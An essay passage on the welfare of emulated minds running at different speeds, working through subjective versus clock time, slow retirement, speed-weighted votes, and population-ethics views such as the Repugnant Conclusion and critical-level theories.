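A week contains 10,080 minutes, so an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed can take a week's holiday in about ten minutes of clock time. The holiday uses as much computing as any other subjective week, but a deadline tomorrow is no reason for an employer to refuse it, even for a whole team. Similarly, a six-minute rest after an hour of work would delay a work copy's next job by about a third of a second.

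If each waking hour is worth +2, the holiday is worth +224 counted in subjective time but only about +0.2 counted in clock time, which would hardly justify the expense.

The holidaymaker would need company at the same speed. If her husband stayed at speed 1 and took ten seconds to answer a message, she would experience a wait of nearly three hours. Families and friends would have to speed up together, and somebody would have to pay for the extra speed for all of them.

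The same arithmetic gives alarming results when a job goes badly. Suppose a manager who lives at human speed starts a team at speed 1,000 and leaves it unchecked for a two-day weekend. Each worker lives through 48,000 hours, or about five and a half years. If a worker spends half of that time at work, at −1 point an hour, they lose 24,000 points. Counted in clock time, they lose only 24 points, the same as in two bad days at speed 1.

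McCluskey's point about owners who check once a day applies to complaints too. If a human takes five minutes to answer a call for help, a worker running 1,000 times faster than a human waits about three and a half subjective days. An employer who took subjective time seriously would need inspectors who run as fast as the workers, or software that pauses each worker after every subjective week until somebody checks on it. Since a stopped copy feels nothing, pausing the workers over a weekend would do them little harm.

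### Slow retirement

An employer's promise of ten years of retirement means little unless the employer also says how fast the copy will run. At a thousandth of human speed, the copy would experience less than four days in ten clock years. Someone who counts clock time would still count this as a decade of leisure, provided at a very low price.

Slow leisure also takes a long time to make up for bad work. Half an hour of leisure at +2 offsets an hour of work at −1, but at a thousandth of human speed that half-hour takes 500 clock hours, or about three weeks. If a bankruptcy or a fire has a 1% chance of ending the retirement in each clock year, a retired copy can expect to last about 100 clock years. It would experience the full century if it ran at human speed, but only about five weeks at a thousandth of that speed.

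However, a slow retirement can still be worthwhile, because savings have more time to earn interest. Suppose a retired copy has saved enough for one subjective year and earns 5% per calendar year after inflation. If memory costs are negligible, it can run at a twentieth of human speed and live on the interest indefinitely. With the same 1% annual risk, it can expect about five subjective years instead of one. Slowing down helps here because the interest rate is higher than the risk. If the risk were 10% a year, the copy could expect only half a subjective year, and it would do better to spend the money quickly.

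### Votes weighted by speed

If each emulation had one vote, a rich candidate could buy an election by paying to run many very slow supporters. A million copies at a millionth of human speed use as much computing as one emulation at human speed, although they need far more memory. Weighting votes by speed would remove most of the advantage, since the million copies would together have one vote.

Subjective time provides another reason to weight votes. A law that lasts one clock year governs a worker at 1,000 times human speed for a thousand years of its life, and a retired copy at a thousandth of human speed for less than nine hours. The worker has more at stake, and so a claim to extra votes on this ground, only if subjective time is what counts, because both live under the law for the same clock year.

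But speed costs money, so weighting votes by speed would give most of the power to whoever could afford the most computing. A million retired copies running at a thousandth of human speed would together have only as many votes as one worker at speed 1,000, and a few workers could outvote them on whether to keep their hardware running. A copy that lasts one hour by its own experience at speed 1,000 would also have a thousand times the vote of a human at speed 1, although the copy would end after 3.6 seconds and the human would have to live under the law for the whole year.

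Democracies don't usually weight votes by how much people have at stake. A 20-year-old will probably live under today's laws for much longer than an 80-year-old, but each has one vote. Equal votes protect people whose interests others might ignore, and slow retired copies would need that protection more than most. So someone could count subjective time when judging how well the workers' lives go and still give every long-lived emulation the same vote, as long as the law limited how many voters anyone could make.

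## How good is good enough when there are very many workers

At 1,000 times human speed, one machine could run 24,000 hour-long copies a day, one after another. A million machines would get through 10 trillion of them in about 14 months. Hanson roughly guesses from earlier eras that the emulation era would have groups of about a trillion and would last only a year or two of calendar time. With that many lives, even a tiny amount of good or bad in each adds up to an enormous total.

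### The Repugnant Conclusion

The *total view* holds that one population is better than another if its summed welfare is greater. Compare 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 50 with 10 trillion people who each have 0.1:

- 10 billion × 50 = 500 billion
- 10 trillion × 0.1 = 1,000 billion

The second population is better on the total view, although each person in it has only a five-hundredth as much welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that a big enough gain in numbers can make up for any loss in the quality of people's lives. Parfit named this result, though Henry Sidgwick had already noticed it in 1874, according to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*.

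*Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit, 2016) compares the larger population, whose lives are barely good, to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each. The heap may contain a lot of milk, but most people don't believe that a large enough number of barely good lives would be better than many excellent ones. Some philosophers think this is only because we can't imagine such large numbers. Parfit replies that, even without imagining them, we can understand the claim that no number would be enough.

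Parfit also points out that a life can be barely worth living in several ways. It might last only an hour, it might be long and full of wonderful things that terrible things almost cancel out, or it might be drab, with nothing bad and hardly anything good. He finds the conclusion much less repugnant if the lives are short, because some of the best things in life would still exist. He says a single ecstatic hour is too brief to be a good life, but nobody could call it barely worth living.

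A copy of a surgeon that spends its hour on a difficult operation has an experience fairly close to the ecstatic hour, while a copy that checks invoices has one closer to the drab life. Parfit notes that people like us can make even a drab life fairly good by composing poems or thinking about intellectual problems, as some political prisoners have done in solitary confinement. The invoice checker is capable of this too, but its work leaves it no time.

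### Can numbers always make up for quality?

Parfit's own answer is that the best lives are so much better than drab ones that no number of drab ones could outweigh them. The usual objection proceeds by small steps. Making everyone in a population of excellent lives slightly worse off, while adding a great many people, looks like an improvement. If it is, repeating the change often enough leads through a series of improvements to a vast population of lives barely worth living.

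Parfit answers that the worlds at each step are only roughly comparable, so the larger one is neither worse nor better. A series of such steps can still end in a worse world. For example, being a doctor might be no worse than being a fairly successful writer, and being a slightly less successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor. Yet being the less successful writer is worse than being the more successful one.

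If he is right, welfares of 50 and 0.1 don't belong on the same scale, and the multiplication above is no guide. A trillion contented hours of invoice checking might then never add up to one rich human life. The surgeon's copy is harder to place, because its hour contains a real achievement but no love affair, no children and no time to enjoy the achievement.

### Adding workers to the people who already exist

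The two populations in the example are alternatives, whereas emulated workers would join humans who exist anyway. Parfit discusses an argument that fits this situation better. It compares three worlds:

| World | Welfare of each original person | Added people per original person | Welfare of each added person | Total per original person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | none | – | 100 |
| Alpha | 200 | 1 million | 1 | 1,000,200 |
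| Y | 2 | 1 million | 2 | 2,000,002 |

Alpha seems better than A, because the original people are twice as well off and everyone else has a life worth living. Y seems better than Alpha, because the same people share a larger total equally. So Y seems better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion again. *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* defends similar steps, arguing that the added people are grateful to exist and that the worse off then gain more than the better off lose.

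Parfit accepts the first step but rejects the second. He thinks Y is worse than Alpha despite its larger total, because Y has lost all its art, science and deep friendship.

Hanson's forecast looks more like Alpha than Y, because he expects biological humans to live comfortably on the margins of emulation society. So if the copies' lives are worth living, someone could reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still welcome the copies.

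But Alpha may be hard to maintain. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds would probably need far fewer resources than humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, there is a powerful argument for giving it to them, since they would get 120 months of life from it. Someone who opposed creating digital minds can't use that opposition as a reason to deny them energy once they exist.

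Parfit suggests that if Alpha and Y were the only options, we might be obliged to choose Y, even though it is worse, for the sake of the many people who would gain. But if A were also available, he suggests, we ought to choose A. For emulations, this would mean not creating workers whom we would later have to impoverish ourselves to support.

Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get the rest. On the total view, that is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They think it might also be over 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because the economy would be so much richer.

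### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers think we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues that several arguments support it, while the case against it rests on an intuition that many things could distort. Tännsjö's *Why we ought to accept the repugnant conclusion* (2002) holds that ordinary lives, even privileged ones, are closer to the neutral level than we like to think. If so, the people in the vast population live roughly as we do, and their world is less repugnant than it seems.

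We dread dying young, rarely kill ourselves, and would rather be awake than unconscious. Ryberg (2004), in *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living*, thinks these facts are weak evidence that most of us are well above zero, because they often reflect biological drives and attachment to our goals rather than a surplus of happiness.

Hanson is broadly on this side, since he likes the idea of adding trillions of emulations with lives worth living. McCluskey suspected that the book also hints that donors might do more good by paying for extra happy emulations than by helping poor people today. He thought the argument deserved more respect and more detailed analysis than it had received.

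However, Tännsjö's point is awkward for Hanson. The closer we are to the neutral level, the less room there is for lives that are worse than ours but still worth living. So if Tännsjö is right, a vast population of barely good lives is easier to accept, but emulated workers are less likely to have such lives.

### Subtracting a critical level

Another reply is that a life has to be better than merely worth living before it makes the world better. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed the best-known version, which subtracts a fixed *critical level* from each life. If *N* people each have welfare *w* and the critical level is *c*, the population's value is

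$$N(w - c)$$

With a critical level of 0.5, the two populations in the first example come out very differently:

- 10 billion × (50 − 0.5) = 495 billion
- 10 trillion × (0.1 − 0.5) = −4,000 billion

The larger population is now much worse than no population at all. An employer who accepted this view would have to give each copy a life worth more than 0.5, and could not make up for a lower value by making a thousand times as many copies.

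But the view implies that creating 10 billion people in torment would be better than creating 10 trillion who are glad to be alive. If each tormented person had a welfare of −100, their total score would be −1,005 billion, which is higher than the larger group's −4,000 billion. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this implication the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit finds the name unfair, because supporters of the view would regret the tormented lives, but he can't see how the view could be true.

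A milder version treats lives between zero and the critical level as neither good nor bad for the world. This avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, but implies that it makes no difference whether the 10 trillion copies have lives worth 0.1 or 0.4, which Parfit suggests calling the Callous Conclusion. On this version, an employer deciding which workforce to create would have no reason to make the copies' hour better unless the improvement raised its value above the critical level of 0.5.

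### One subtraction for each life

Critical levels cause special trouble for short-lived copies, because the formula subtracts *c* once per life, however long the life is. Take 24 hours of work, each worth +0.4, and assume that an hour feels the same whoever does it. An employer could use 24 copies for an hour each, or a single copy for the whole day:

| | Total view | Critical level of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
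| 24 copies for one hour each | 24 × 0.4 = +9.6 | 24 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −2.4 |
| One copy for 24 hours | 24 × 0.4 = +9.6 | 9.6 − 0.5 = +9.1 |

The total view sees no difference. With a critical level, the same hours are bad in one arrangement and good in the other.

A critical level of 0.5 is also far too low if it is meant to represent a reasonably good human life. Someone who lives for 80 years is awake for about 467,000 hours, so at +0.1 an hour their lifetime welfare is roughly 46,700. If that were the critical level, no copy that lasts an hour could reach it. Adding even a copy whose hour was ecstatic would make the world worse on the original version of the view, and could not make it better on the milder version.

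Setting the critical level per hour is the obvious repair, because a short life then needs less total welfare to add value to the world, but it can make it bad for the world that someone lives longer. Suppose the level is 0.1 an hour and a retired person has one more year at +0.05. Her extra 5,840 waking hours add 292 points of welfare to her life, yet the formula subtracts 292 from the value of the world, even though she is glad of the year and nobody else loses anything by it.

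The total depends on what counts as a life. If 16,000 one-hour copies are forgotten parts of the original line's life, their hours at +0.4 each add 6,400. If they are separate people, we must also subtract a critical level of 0.5 for each, which brings the total to −1,600. Parfit's doubts about whether identity is a sharp notion are therefore a serious problem for critical levels, since a difference of 8,000 points shouldn't depend on a question that may have no answer.

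Someone who rejects critical levels could still face this problem because of how copies end. Shulman and Bostrom expect that ordinary software practices, applied to digital minds, could lead to "extremely large numbers of short lives and deaths". They note that if death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it prevents, faster turnover means more of that badness per year lived. Subtracting 0.5 for every ending would change the sums in the table exactly as the critical level does, except that the one-day copy would lose the 0.5 only if its employer ended it.

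### Views on which a good life is no reason to create it

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. If so, the fact that the 10 trillion lives would be good is no reason to create them, and the same would be true if they were excellent. Shulman and Bostrom point out that most people would find a strict version of this view too extreme. It implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, because those people don't exist yet.

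More popular versions are asymmetric: creating a bad life is a harm, but creating a good one is not a benefit. Suppose an employer makes 1,000 copies. The hour is worth +30 to each of 990 copies, and −120 to each of the other ten, who spend it in fear. On the total view, the sum is 29,700 − 1,200 = 28,500, so making the copies is good. On a simple asymmetric view, only the −1,200 counts, so the copies' welfare gives a reason against making them and none in favour.

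This standard would be demanding for any large workforce, since a few copies in every million are bound to have a terrible hour, and for parents, since every child has some chance of a miserable life. A defender can say that having children matters a great deal to people who already exist, and that cheaper plumbing matters much less. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a weaker version, on which we have no duty to fill the future with happiness but must keep its total welfare above zero. That version would allow the employer's 1,000 copies, because the good hours more than offset the bad ones.

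Some philosophers doubt that good lives can always offset bad ones. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and constant suffering of trillions. *The weight of suffering* (2022) gives an argument that it couldn't. Its two main premises, put roughly, are these:

1. Some number of terrible lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad.
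2. Adding good lives makes the world worse if enough bad lives come with them.

By the second premise, for any population of good lives, some number of slightly bad ones would outweigh it. By the first, the terrible lives are worse than that number of slightly bad ones, so they outweigh the good lives too. Since this works for any population of good lives, no such population can outweigh the terrible ones.

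A supporter of the total view will reject the first premise, because enough slightly boring hours add up to more than any fixed amount of torment. But anyone who accepts both premises should worry less about the average copy and more about the worst-treated ones. If one copy in a million were in agony, a workforce of 10 trillion would include 10 million copies in agony, and no improvement in the other copies' hours would make up for their suffering.

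### A small mistake about zero

All these sums assume that somebody has measured the copies' welfare correctly. If their average welfare appears to be 0.1, but the estimate could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, nobody knows whether the total for 10 trillion copies is positive or negative. In billions, and assuming that every copy is at the average, the possibilities include:

| True average | Total view | Critical level of 0.5 | Only bad lives count |
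|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1,000 | −6,000 | −1,000 |
| +0.1 | +1,000 | −4,000 | 0 |
| +0.3 | +3,000 | −2,000 | 0 |

If the three cases are equally likely, the average on the total view is +1,000 billion, so someone who maximises expected welfare would make the copies and accept a one-in-three chance of doing enormous harm. On the asymmetric view the average is about −333 billion, so the uncertainty itself is a reason not to make them. On the critical-level view, nobody should make them in any of the three cases.

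Studying more copies wouldn't necessarily help. If the errors were independent, so that a researcher overrated some copies and underrated others by about 0.2, they would nearly cancel out in an average over 10 trillion copies. But a mistake of 0.2 about where zero is shifts every copy's score in the same direction, so the total is wrong by 2 trillion however many copies the researcher studies.

Better evidence about where zero lies is hard to get. Engineers could monitor an emulation for the patterns of brain activity that accompany suffering in humans. This would detect fear or pain, but it wouldn't show whether mild boredom is slightly better or worse than nothing. The skipping test has a further weakness, because someone who would skip a dull flight in the middle of a long life might want to stay awake for it if it was the last thing she ever experienced. Perhaps a dull hour is worth more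 than the test implies. Ryberg would suspect that her choice only shows how strongly we want to go on living.

It may be easier to move the copies away from zero than to find out exactly where zero is. Suppose that short breaks and better company would raise each copy's welfare from 0.1 to 0.4, but would cost 2% more hardware, so that the same budget pays for about 9.8 trillion copies. On the total view, the result is

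$$9.8 \text{ trillion} \times 0.4 = 3{,}920 \text{ billion}$$

This is almost four times the original 1,000 billion, and it is still positive if the estimate is too high by 0.2. The same trade would lower the total for people whose welfare is 50, because having 2% fewer lives would remove more welfare than an extra 0.3 each would add. The total view can rank a vast number of barely good lives above a few excellent ones, but it also gives strong reasons to improve barely good lives when doing so reduces their number only slightly.

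An employer with thin margins would probably still leave his copies at 0.1, unless breaks raised their output or the law made his competitors pay for breaks too.
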